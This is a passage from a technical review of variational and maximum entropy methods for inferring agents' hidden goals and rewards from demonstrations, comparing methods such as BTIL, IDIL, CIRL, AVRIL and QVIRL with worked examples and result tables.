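Write $D$ for the record, $z$ for the goals and $\theta$ for the parameters, and let $q(z,\theta)$ be any distribution over the two unknowns. By Bayes' rule, $p(D)=p(D,z,\theta)/p(z,\theta\mid D)$ for every $z$ and $\theta$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z,\theta)$, and averaging over $q$ gives

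$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D,z,\theta)-\log q(z,\theta)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,\theta)\,\|\,p(z,\theta\mid D)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of the log-ratio between $q$ and the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The first term is therefore a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, the log-probability of the data, and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The observer can raise the ELBO without knowing the posterior, because computing it requires only the joint probability.

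EM is the special case in which $\theta$ has a single value and $q$ covers only the goals. The bound is then

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q,\theta)=\log p(D\mid\theta)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid D,\theta)\big)$$

The E step sets $q(z)$ to the exact goal posterior, which makes the divergence zero. The M step then raises the bound by changing $\theta$. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) point out in *Variational Inference* that this works only if the observer can compute averages under the exact posterior of the hidden variables. The forward-backward pass can compute these averages for a short list of goals. Computing them is much harder when the goal is a continuous position or when the parameters are uncertain too.

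The main alternative to variational inference is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior. Given enough time, the samples can approximate the posterior as accurately as the observer wants, while a variational approximation can be no better than the best member of the chosen family of distributions. Blei and colleagues recommend variational inference for large datasets and for trying out many models quickly.

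### Treating the goal and β as independent

The most common family is mean field, which treats the unknowns as independent, so that $q(z,\theta)=q(z)\,q(\theta)$. With one factor held constant, the best choice for the other is

$$q(z)\propto\exp\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(D,z,\theta)\big],\qquad q(\theta)\propto\exp\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(D,z,\theta)\big]$$

The observer alternates between the two updates, and each one raises the ELBO or leaves it unchanged.

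The corridor is small enough to compare the result with the exact posterior. Let $r$ be the probability that $q$ gives to the right-hand goal and $b$ the probability it gives to $\beta=1$. The agent's net two steps to the right make the log-odds of the right-hand goal 4 if $\beta=1$ and 1 if $\beta=0.25$. The log-odds of $\beta=1$ are $-0.11$ if the goal is on the right and $-3.11$ if it is on the left. The two updates are therefore

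$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=4b+1(1-b),\qquad \log\frac{b}{1-b}=-0.11\,r-3.11\,(1-r)$$

| Round | $r$ (right-hand goal) | $b$ ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.399 |

In this example, every starting value leads to the same probability for the right-hand goal, about 0.90. The exact probability is 0.83, so the approximation lowers the probability of the left-hand goal from 0.17 to about 0.10.

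The error comes from how the mean-field update uses its estimate of $\beta$. The estimate itself matches the exact posterior, which also gives $\beta=1$ a probability of 0.40. Exact inference averages the probability of the right-hand goal over the two values of $\beta$: $0.40\times0.98+0.60\times0.73=0.83$. The mean-field update averages the log-odds instead: $0.40\times4+0.60\times1=2.2$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. This result is higher because a consistent agent's very high log-odds raise the average more than its probability of 0.98 does in exact inference.

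The four combinations show what the independence assumption rules out.

| Goal | $\beta$ | Exact | Mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Left | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

If the agent wants the left-hand goal, it is almost certainly inconsistent, because it spent most of its steps going the wrong way. If it wants the right-hand goal, either value of $\beta$ is plausible. A mean-field distribution must use the same probabilities for $\beta$ in both cases, so it can't give much weight to an inconsistent agent with the left-hand goal without also giving weight to a consistent one, which the record makes very unlikely. The KL divergence heavily penalises probability where the true posterior has almost none, so the best compromise is to lower the probability of the left-hand goal.

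Blei and colleagues say that variational inference generally understates the posterior's variance for this reason. For example, for two normally distributed unknowns with a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field approximation has the right means but only 19% of the true variance for each unknown. Structured variational inference uses a richer family that keeps some of the dependence, which reduces the error but makes the optimization harder.

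Rewards have the same problem, because the long-run values $Q$ of different actions are strongly correlated. Adding a constant to every action's value in a state leaves a Boltzmann policy unchanged, so demonstrations reveal more about differences between values than about their level. The Bellman equation also links the values along a path. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) therefore model the correlations explicitly in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a set of coordinates for every state-action pair, and pairs with nearby coordinates have highly correlated values. The Bellman equation then converts this distribution over values into one over rewards, which takes much less computation than solving a planning problem for each candidate reward.

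An earlier variational method, by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), put a distribution on rewards but used a single estimate of the $Q$-values. Bajgar and colleagues explain that this ties the rewards to one policy and makes the reward posterior too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues' method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. However, it infers a single reward function and assumes $\beta$ is known, so adding latent goals would again require choosing which dependences to keep.

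### Counting actions when the goals are uncertain

Seo and Unhelkar's Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL, 2022) applies mean-field inference to hidden goals and policies. Each teammate has two tables. One gives the probability of each action for every combination of state and goal, and the other gives the probabilities of changing goals. BTIL infers both tables and the sequence of goals.

Each row of a table has a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations. When the goals are unknown, BTIL adds expected counts to these:

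$$w_{sza}=u_a+\sum_{t:\,s_t=s,\;a_t=a} q(z_t=z)$$

where $u_a$ is the prior count and $q(z_t=z)$ is the current probability that the goal at step $t$ was $z$. Suppose a mouse passes a junction four times. It turns left on three trips, for which the probabilities of "water" are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and right on one trip, for which the probability is 0.2. With prior counts of 1, the "water" row then has a count of 3.0 for left and 1.2 for right. The rest of each turn goes to the other goals. BTIL updates the counts for changes of goal in the same way, using the probability of each pair of successive goals.

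To get the goal probabilities, BTIL runs a forward-backward pass like the one described for EM, but replaces each action probability with

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s,z)=\exp\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log\pi(a\mid s,z)\big]=\exp\Big(\psi(w_{sza})-\psi\big(\textstyle\sum_{a'}w_{sza'}\big)\Big)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large counts. BTIL treats the probabilities of the next goal in the same way. This is where uncertainty about the policy enters. If the counts are 90 for left and 10 for right, $\tilde\pi$ is 0.90 for left and 0.096 for right, which is close to the plain proportions. With counts of 9 and 1, the figures are 0.89 and 0.059. A single right turn therefore counts against this goal almost as if mice pursuing it turned right 6% of the time, although the average under the posterior is still 10%. As in the corridor, averaging logarithms exaggerates the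 evidence, and the problem is worst for actions the observer has rarely seen.

BTIL's variational approximation preserves the dependence between goals at different steps and treats only the goal sequence and the tables as independent of each other. This assumption is reasonable when there is plenty of data, because each sequence then has little influence on the tables.

Labels are easy to include because the recorded goal at a labelled step has probability 1, so the action adds a whole count to one row. A few labels also establish which goal is which. Without them, swapping the names of two goals throughout the model changes nothing, so the observer has to work out afterwards which one is the box at the top left. In simulations with 20 labelled demonstrations, adding 180 unlabelled ones brought the recovered policies closer to the true ones.

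The policy tables limit the size of the task. In the box-moving game, a $7\times7$ grid with three boxes has 38,988 states. With five goals and six actions, each player's policy needs more than a million entries. Most of these concern situations that never appear in the data, so BTIL can only return the prior for them. The computation needed for the forward-backward pass also grows quickly with team size, because BTIL tracks every combination of the teammates' goals. Tracking combinations seems avoidable, because the teammates' goals in this model are independent given all the states and actions, so a separate pass for each person would give the same answer.

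### Replacing the tables with networks

*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) replaces the tables with neural networks, which can handle continuous positions and generalise to states missing from the data. It also changes the objective used in BTIL, which fits action probabilities to each recorded step. An agent that copies actions step by step may make a small error, reach an unfamiliar state and make larger errors from there. IDIL instead compares how often the expert and the learner reach each situation, so drifting away from the expert's usual states counts as an error.

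The quantity it matches is the discounted frequency of each combination of state, action, current goal and previous goal, written $\rho(s,a,z,z^-)$. Matching only the states and actions would not be enough, because different combinations of policies and switching rules can produce the same frequencies. Seo and Unhelkar prove that two models have the same full frequencies exactly when they agree on two simpler sets, $\rho(s,a,z)$ and $\rho(s,z,z^-)$. This lets IDIL divide the problem into two ordinary imitation problems:

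1. Use the current model to find the most probable sequence of goals for each unlabelled demonstration, with the Viterbi algorithm.
2. Run the current model in the environment to see which situations it reaches.
3. Update the policy, treating the state and goal together as the situation and the action as the choice.
4. Update the switching rule, treating the state and previous goal as the situation and the next goal as the choice.
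5. Repeat.

For steps 3 and 4, IDIL uses IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns $Q$-values and avoids the often unstable adversarial training of methods such as GAIL. The procedure resembles EM but is no longer variational inference. It assigns a single sequence of goals to each demonstration, so a goal with a 51% chance of being correct counts as much as one with a 99% chance. Its convergence result is also weaker than EM's. The error is guaranteed to fall only if the updates are small and several approximations to the expert's frequencies agree. Even then, the error is measured against inferred goals, which may be wrong.

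The team tested IDIL on an agent that visits landmarks in any order, on a one-person version of the box-moving game, and on 66 recordings of people playing the original game with a computer partner. The table compares the rewards earned by IDIL's policies with those earned by plain IQ-Learn, which does not model goals, and Option-GAIL, an adversarial method with switching goals. The last column gives the share of steps for which IDIL inferred the right goal when 20% of the demonstrations had labels.

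| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL | IDIL's goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 | 0.93 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 | 0.83 |
| Boxes, simulated expert | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200.0 | −45.5 | 0.62 |
| Boxes, human players | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200.0 | −68.3 | 0.60 |

Modelling goals makes a large difference in the landmark tasks, where experts in the same place may move in opposite directions. In the box tasks, IQ-Learn earns as much as the expert without using goals, so a high reward there doesn't show that a method has inferred the players' goals. IDIL's goal accuracy is also lowest in these tasks. On what appear to be the same human recordings, BTIL identified the goal at about 80% of steps with 20% of the labels. The two papers set up the problem differently, since IDIL treats the computer partner as part of the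 environment, but moving from tables to networks may have reduced accuracy somewhat where a table is small enough to fit.

### Training a network to infer goals

So far, the observer runs a new calculation for every trajectory. Amortized inference instead trains a network $q_\xi(z\mid\tau)$ that takes a trajectory $\tau$ and outputs a distribution over goals. Training is slow, but the trained network can process a new trajectory almost immediately. But because all trajectories share the weights $\xi$, the network's output for an unusual trajectory may be worse than the result of a separate calculation.

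Iqbal and Pearson (2017), in *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, used this approach on about 7,000 rounds of a video game played by pairs of macaques. One monkey steered a ball towards a line on the right of the screen, and the other moved a goalie up and down to block it. In the model, each player's latent goal is a point on the screen that can move at every time step. A simple controller, like those in thermostats and cruise control, turns the distance between the avatar and this point into a joystick movement.

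The next goal depends on the state of the game. Networks propose several attractive points $\mu_k$, each with a weight and a strength $\Lambda_k$. The model picks one point at random according to the weights and draws the new goal from a normal distribution with mean

$$(1+\Lambda_k)^{-1}(g_{t-1}+\Lambda_k\,\mu_k)$$

On average, the goal moves halfway from its old position to the chosen point if $\Lambda_k$ is 1, and three quarters of the way if it is 3. This form avoids a normalizing constant that would make a more general value function very hard to sample from.

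Iqbal and Pearson trained the inference network and the model of the players together. At each step, they drew one round of play, sampled a sequence of goals from the inference network, estimated the ELBO from that sample, and adjusted both the network and the model. This is EM with an approximate E step, because it infers a distribution over the goals but estimates a single value for each parameter.

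The fitted model produced all the main types of ball path in the data, while two more general neural models produced only some of them (mode collapse). The comparison was visual, and nobody knows where the monkeys intended to go, so the experiment supports the model of movement more than the inferred goals. The goals were also partly arbitrary, because once the joystick is at its limit, a more distant goal produces the same movement. The team had to add a penalty to keep goals on the screen.

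### When the model ignores the goal

A flexible model can fit the data well without learning anything about goals. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the inference network outputs the prior for every trajectory, and the policy is the same for every goal.

The ELBO does not prevent this. For one trajectory it equals

$$\log p(\tau)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\xi(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z\mid\tau)\big)$$

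If the policy can depend on everything the agent has done so far, it can reproduce the full mixture of behaviour without using $z$. For example, if a mouse has taken three turns towards the water, those turns are enough to predict a fourth. When the policy ignores $z$, the true posterior equals the prior, so the inference network can match it perfectly and the divergence is zero. A model that uses goals can fit the data equally well, but any error in its inference network lowers its ELBO. The collapsed model therefore achieves an ELBO at least as high as the model that uses goals, and is easier to learn.

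One remedy is to restrict the policy so that it needs the goal. In BTIL, the policy depends only on the current state and goal, so the goal has to explain why a player who repeatedly passes the same spot heads for one box for a while and then for another. The controller in the macaque model needs a goal to steer towards. Goal labels also help, because a collapsed model can predict the labelled goals no better than the prior does.

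Another remedy is to reward the model for making the goal matter. Adversarial imitation needs this because GAIL only requires the learner's states and actions to look like the experts' overall. In Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, the policy receives a random code $c$ at the start of each run and keeps it throughout. A second network, $Q(c\mid\tau)$, tries to recover the code from the resulting behaviour. The training objective adds the bound

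$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c\mid\tau)\big]+H(c)\;\le\;I(c;\tau)$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code and $I(c;\tau)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the behaviour reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is 0.69. If the code has no effect, $Q$ can do no better than give each one a probability of one half, and the bound is zero. If the behaviour lets $Q$ give the true code a probability of 0.9, the bound is 0.59.

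Li and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a person overtook another car on the left or on the right. Without labels, the network grouped 81.9% of the recorded moments correctly, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. It classified each moment separately to save computation, so combining the evidence across a whole manoeuvre might have been more accurate. Ordinary GAIL blended the two manoeuvres, passing on the right and then swerving left.

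Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, applied the same solution to learning rewards. Their method, PEMIRL, uses unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks to learn an inference network and a reward function that depends on the inferred goal. Given one demonstration of a new task, it infers the goal and therefore the reward.

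Further tests changed the environment. In one, a simulated point had to reach a target in a maze after a barrier moved from left to right. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while every alternative scored about −29. In another, a four-legged robot had to walk with two legs shortened and disabled. PEMIRL scored 153, against 331 for the expert and negative scores for the alternatives. When the environment stayed the same, PEMIRL did about as well as methods that copied the policy directly, so the benefit came from having a reward to plan with.

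The information term was essential in the maze test. When the team removed it, the score fell from −14.1 to −39.2, below the methods that simply copied the old route. The complete method scored lower in this comparison than in the main test. But the term only makes the code detectable. If drivers differ more visibly in speed than in destination, a code that separates fast drivers from slow ones can satisfy the term as well as one that separates drivers by destination.

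### Learning goals through practice

Training on the ELBO requires the probability of a trajectory given a goal, which for a maximum entropy agent includes the hard-to-compute constant $Z_g$. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, first posted in October 2025, avoids the constant by reversing the KL divergence. Its method, CIRL, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g),\;\tau\sim p(\tau\mid g)}\big[\log q_\xi(g\mid\tau)\big]$$

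This needs only samples. The learner picks a goal, tries to reach it, and trains the inference network to recover the goal from the path. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts to reach the water and 1,000 to go home, and 300 of the water attempts and 100 of the home attempts pass through a certain corridor. The network should learn to give water a probability of 75% for a path through this corridor. The samples account for the constant because 1,000 attempts produce 1,000 paths however large the rewards for that goal are.

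The reversed divergence also gives a different result when the approximation treats the unknowns as independent, because the best such approximation is then the product of the exact marginal probabilities. In the corridor example, it would give the right-hand goal its exact probability of 0.83. The learner would have to practise with different values of $\beta$ as well as different goals to get this result. CIRL varies only the goal and uses its own policy in place of the demonstrator's, as Verma and Rao did in 2006, so it can infer the wrong goal when the demonstrator plans differently.

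CIRL learns without rewards or demonstrations. It estimates how often it has visited each part of the environment and practises reaching the least familiar states. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to identify which states tend to follow a given action, gives it a policy for reaching any goal. After training, CIRL receives one demonstration, infers the goal and acts to reach it without further training.

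The paper also calls its inference network "mean field", but in a different sense. The network computes a distribution over goals from each step and multiplies these distributions together. This loses nothing in principle, because the log-posterior of a maximum entropy agent's goal is a sum over steps, with the constant shared equally among them. But the network outputs a normal distribution at each step, and a product of normal distributions has a single peak, so the network can't represent both possibilities when the demonstrator could be heading for either of two distant places.

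The main experiments use a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, another that pushes an object, and a four-legged "ant". The experts demonstrated 2,000 goals, and the score was the learner's reward as a fraction of the expert's. CIRL outperformed all the baselines:

- a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the action from the most similar state in the demonstration;
- forward-backward (FB) representations, which learn policies for many reward functions and infer the reward from the states the demonstrator visits;
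- HILP, another method that learns general-purpose policies without rewards;
- a version of FB trained on the expert's own data.

Its score on the reaching task was nearly perfect. In every environment tested, multiplying the evidence from separate steps worked better than giving the network the whole path at once.

The paper also shows why counting visited states, as FB does, can give the wrong goal. An agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or try to reach state 2. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and state 2 has no exit. A demonstrator who always tries to reach state 2 clearly prefers it. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in state 1, so FB infers a preference for state 1 and produces a policy that stays there. With a more typical discount factor of 0.99, this mistake occurs only if fewer than about one attempt in 100 succeeds.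 The problem mainly affects goals that are hard to reach, which is where $Z_g$ matters most.

The main tests gave CIRL an advantage because their experts also used contrastive reinforcement learning, so its assumption that the demonstrator acts as CIRL would was close to true. A fairer test used experts trained with a different algorithm to make the ant run forward, jump or flip, tasks that involve more than reaching a place. CIRL again lost less reward than FB and HILP once its goals included the ant's velocity and rotation. Each policy came from a single training run, so the size of these advantages is uncertain. CIRL also needs a simulator to train in, so it can't be used on most recordings of animals and people.

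## Maximum entropy and variational approaches compared

In IRL, "maximum entropy" and "variational" refer to different parts of a method. Maximum entropy describes how an agent with a given reward acts. Variational inference approximates a posterior, however the agent acts. A method can use both, either or neither.

Methods can use the same policy formula but assume different kinds of agent. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Boltzmann policy, but point out that their agent is outside the maximum entropy framework because its $Q$-values contain only reward, with no bonus for randomising.

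Some methods combine the two approaches. CIRL and PEMIRL use a variational network to infer the goal of a maximum entropy agent. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) assumes a maximum entropy agent and uses variational inference to fit a policy with several peaks.

| | Variational approximation | No variational approximation |
|---|---|---|
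| Maximum entropy agent | CIRL; PEMIRL; Freymuth and colleagues | Ziebart and colleagues; Sanghvi and colleagues |
| Other agent model | Chan and van der Schaar; Bajgar and colleagues; Seo and Unhelkar (BTIL); Iqbal and Pearson | Sheng and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Baker and colleagues; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |

EM with an exact goal posterior belongs in the right-hand column, although it is formally a special case of variational inference. A method in the top right differs from one in the bottom left in both its agent model and its inference, so a better score cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

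### What the choice of inference changes

Computing an exact posterior over goals takes very little time when the list of goals is short. In the mouse labyrinth, one round of EM in PRISM takes 1.92 seconds, and Sheng and colleagues attribute only 0.03 seconds of that to computing the responsibilities. A variational approximation to the goals could hardly make the round faster.

An exact posterior is exact only under the model that the observer has assumed. PRISM can treat each step separately because its model has no direct link between one goal and the next. BTIL keeps that link and also allows for uncertainty about the policy, but its posterior is approximate. BTIL's answer may still be closer to the truth than PRISM's exact one if its model is more realistic.

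The case for variational inference is stronger for the policy parameters. Standard maximum entropy IRL returns one reward function, even if the demonstrations fit many. A Bayesian posterior covers all the compatible rewards that the prior allows, but Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated this approach only in fairly simple environments. The original sampling method solves a planning problem for every candidate reward. Chan and van der Schaar explain that, with deep networks, one problem can take hours to solve, and the sampler may need to solve thousands.

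Their own method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), trains two networks together just once. One gives a mean and variance for the reward, and the other gives $Q$-values. The objective has three parts:

- the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the $Q$-values;
- a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior;
- a term, with weight $\lambda$, that favours $Q$-values whose implied rewards are probable under the reward distribution.

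AVRIL doesn't need the transition probabilities, whereas PRISM and the original maximum entropy methods do. This is because AVRIL starts with $Q$-values rather than because it uses variational inference. If an action with a $Q$-value of 5 leads to a state worth 6, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the immediate reward must be $5-0.9\times6=-0.4$. A recorded transition therefore gives an estimate of the reward without planning, although Bajgar and colleagues note that an estimate from a single next state is exact only if the outcome is certain. IQ-Learn estimates rewards the same way, with a maximum entropy agent and a single estimate of the $Q$-values.

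### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Suppose water is 3 metres left of the middle of a corridor and home is 3 metres right of it. An animal goes to each on half of its trips, and its stopping points vary around each goal with a standard deviation of half a metre. Let $p$ be the distribution of all its stopping points. An observer wants to approximate $p$ with a normal distribution $q$, which has only one peak.

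The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages the log-ratio of $p$ to $q$ over the places where the animal stops, so it is large if $q$ gives any of these places too little probability. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages the log-ratio of $q$ to $p$ over the places that $q$ predicts, so it is large if $q$ predicts places where the animal almost never stops.

| Approximation $q$ | Forward, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | Reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ |
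|---|---|---|
| Centred on the middle, standard deviation 3.04 m | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Centred on the water, standard deviation 0.5 m | 35.3 | 0.7 |

The forward divergence favours the broad distribution, which averages over the two goals. It puts 49% of its probability within 2 metres of the middle, where the animal stops on about 2% of trips. The reverse divergence favours a narrow distribution that covers only one goal. Narrow distributions around water and home fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on where the optimization starts.

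If $q$ can have two peaks, both divergences can fall to zero, so the direction does not matter. The same applies to a short list of goals, because an observer can give water and home a probability of one half each. The direction matters when $q$ is too simple to match the true distribution, as when a goal can be any point on a map or when $q$ treats related unknowns as independent.

Fitting a model by maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, while maximising the ELBO minimises the reverse divergence. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes maximum entropy IRL in the forward form, as a search for the reward that minimises the divergence from the expert's paths to the model's. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* also uses the forward direction, but for a variational goal posterior, so maximum entropy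 methods do not always average and variational methods do not always settle on one goal. The two objectives also compare different distributions, over paths for maximum likelihood and over the unknowns for the ELBO.

### Keeping several solutions

Freymuth and colleagues use the reverse direction but avoid settling on one solution. Their policy is a mixture of normal distributions, and each component can converge on a different way of doing the task.

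Their method, V-IRL, also recovers a reward. For a maximum entropy agent whose actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-probability of a path equals its reward plus a constant, so estimating how often the experts take each path gives the reward up to that constant. V-IRL builds this estimate in rounds, training a classifier in each round to distinguish the experts' paths from the current model's. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of a path's probability under the experts to its probability under the model. If the experts take a path four times as often as the model predicts, the classifier should add $\log 4$, or about 1.39, to that path's reward. The final reward is the sum of these corrections and the path's log-probability under the starting model.

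The policy that supplies the model's paths may miss some of the experts' solutions. Freymuth and colleagues therefore draw half the training samples from a smoothed copy of the demonstrations, which includes every solution the experts used.

One test of V-IRL used a path made of five segments, each of which can go up or down, so there are 32 efficient combinations. V-IRL was first trained with a 10-component policy, and a new 25-component policy was then fitted to the recovered reward. The new policy found routes that the first one had missed. A version based on the adversarial method AIRL also learned good routes during training, but its reward mostly led the new policy back to those same routes. A reward with many peaks is useful if the environment changes, because an agent can choose another route when one is blocked.

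The evidence comes only from this task and an artificial one with up to 50 peaks. V-IRL recovers one reward function for all the experts, rather than one for each goal. Its mixture components might correspond to the experts' intentions, but the experiments measure the quality of the reward and policy, not the accuracy of goal labels.

### How the variational methods perform

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, using it to predict whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator and, in some tests, whether they also gave antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and precision of the methods tested, but the differences were small. For ventilation alone, every method scored between 0.904 and 0.920 on a standard measure of how well it ranks cases, where 1 is perfect. In three simulated control tasks, AVRIL could match the demonstrator with at most 15 demonstrations,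 though it sometimes needed more demonstrations than specialised imitation methods did.

These scores measure imitation, but the main reason to use AVRIL is its posterior over rewards. Bajgar and colleagues tested this posterior on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. They compared AVRIL and their own method, QVIRL, with a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler called ValueWalk. If the 90% intervals in the table are accurate, they should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The last column scores a policy that plans with the average inferred reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

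| Method | True reward in 90% interval | Expert's action probability in 90% interval | Score of resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (MCMC) | 89% | 91% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 91% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 73% | −22 |

AVRIL was therefore far too confident, even though Bajgar and colleagues chose its $\lambda$ to match the sampler as closely as possible on ten other gridworlds. When $\lambda$ is too low, AVRIL's reward distribution returns to the prior, and when it is too high, the distribution shrinks towards a single estimate. The poor policy score doesn't contradict the earlier results, because Chan and van der Schaar took their policy directly from the $Q$-values instead of planning with the inferred reward, and a method can imitate an agent well even when the reward it infers is misleading.

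The posterior also affects what an observer can learn next. When each method was used to choose where to request further demonstrations, QVIRL improved almost as fast as the sampler, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

QVIRL also does well with little data. In a simulated lunar landing and a driving task, it predicted held-out actions well after one demonstration, while the other methods overfitted at first. This advantage mostly disappeared with more data, as all the methods reached the expert's level with 15 landing demonstrations or three driving demonstrations.

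The closest comparison between QVIRL and a maximum entropy method, IQ-Learn, uses two Atari games with 20 demonstrations each. The two methods earned similar rewards: 19.7 for QVIRL and 20.0 for IQ-Learn in *Pong*, and 701 and 740 in *Space Invaders*. But QVIRL assigned much higher log-probabilities to withheld actions, at −2.1 against −12.4 in *Pong* and −5.2 against −9.0 in *Space Invaders*. QVIRL averages over its uncertainty about the $Q$-values, which makes its predictions less extreme. Lowering $\beta$ in IQ-Learn to make its predictions less extreme might therefore achieve some of the same gain more easily.

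### Gui and Doshi's lower bound

In *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gui and Doshi (2023) present VLB-IRL, which uses variational inference to estimate whether each action is "optimal", instead of inferring a posterior over goals or rewards. In practice, "optimal" means that the action looks like the expert's. A classifier estimates this hidden variable from the state and action. The method computes a second estimate from the action's advantage under the inferred reward, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the value of a state. VLB-IRL adjusts the reward to reduce the reverse KL divergence between the two estimates, and trains a policy on that reward.

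They compared VLB-IRL with several adversarial and other imitation methods on simulated robots and a lunar lander. They trained five models per method and tested them over 50 episodes. The table gives average rewards for some of the tasks, comparing VLB-IRL with the best baseline tested on each.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Best baseline | VLB-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Near-optimal | 3,606 | 3,524 (IQ-Learn) | 3,588 |
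| Ant | Near-optimal | 5,547 | 5,321 (GAIL) | 5,422 |
| Hopper | Noisy | 2,410 | 2,644 (GAIL) | 2,786 |
| Ant | Noisy | 4,588 | 4,739 (IQ-Learn) | 5,125 |
| Lunar lander | Noisy | 241 | 239 (EBIL) | 238 |
| Feeding a person | From a trained policy | 118 | −30 (IQ-Learn) | 88 |
| Scratching an itch | From a trained policy | 62 | −15 (IQ-Learn) | 12 |

VLB-IRL performs well, especially on the assistive tasks, where the agent receives a positive reward only when it completes the goal. The results for scratching are less certain, with a standard deviation of 24 around an average of 12.

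It is less clear that the lower bound explains this success. In Gui and Doshi's model, the probability of the recorded steps doesn't depend on the reward once the observer sums over both values of the optimality variable. Raising the bound therefore makes the reward agree better with the classifier without making the demonstrations more probable. Gui and Doshi attribute some of the robustness to noise to the reverse divergence, which tends to settle on one peak. But the optimality variable has only two values, so the divergence in either direction is smallest when the reward network's estimate matches the classifier's. The direction can matter only if the network can't match the classifier everywhere, and the baselines differ from VLB-IRL in too many other ways to isolate the effect of direction.

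Sources disagree about which direction of the KL divergence AIRL minimises. Freymuth and colleagues describe it as reverse, while Gui and Doshi list it as forward in their comparison of methods. Gui and Doshi also acknowledge that they have not established how tight their bound is, and that VLB-IRL may not converge to the best answer.

### The missing test with hidden goals

All these performance tests use a single reward function. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to score a maximum entropy method and a variational method on the same task with hidden, changing goals.

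The closest comparison is the frustration gridworld by Sheng and colleagues, which tests maximum causal entropy IRL with only one reward function and includes no variational method. Even so, the results suggest that how a method models the agent and fits its rewards can matter more than how it infers goals. For the "goal" policy, PRISM and HIQL had almost the same error, while maximum causal entropy IRL had more than twice the error of PRISM's reward solver used without switching.

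A better test would be to simulate an agent with known goal switches, fit all four combinations in the two-way table using the same form of reward, and score both the recovered policies and the goal labels.

### When each choice makes sense

It is reasonable to assume a maximum entropy agent when the demonstrator often has several equally good ways to continue and uses all of them, but the assumption is poor for an agent that follows fixed habits or doesn't plan. An observer with enough data can compare agent models by how well they predict withheld behaviour.

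When there are only a few discrete goals, the observer should normally compute the goal posterior exactly. Variational inference becomes worthwhile when the goal is a continuous position, or when a trained network has to interpret many new recordings quickly. The forward direction needs examples of behaviour with known goals, which a learner with a simulator can generate. An observer with only unlabelled recordings will usually have to use the ELBO, preferably with a mixture if several distant goals are plausible.

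A single estimate of the parameters is adequate when the observer has seen many actions in every state that matters. With only a few demonstrations, a posterior is more useful, particularly if the observer must avoid risks or decide what to observe next. MCMC is the safer option in a small environment with known transitions. In larger environments, the results for AVRIL and QVIRL favour a variational method that represents uncertainty about the $Q$-values as well as the rewards.

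## When the agent's beliefs are unknown too

A person opens an empty kitchen cupboard. They may have wanted biscuits and wrongly believed there were some inside, or they may have known it was empty and wanted somewhere to put a saucepan. Most of the methods described so far assume that the agent knows its surroundings, so they can only consider explanations like the second. An observer who allows for false beliefs can consider both, but must infer the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

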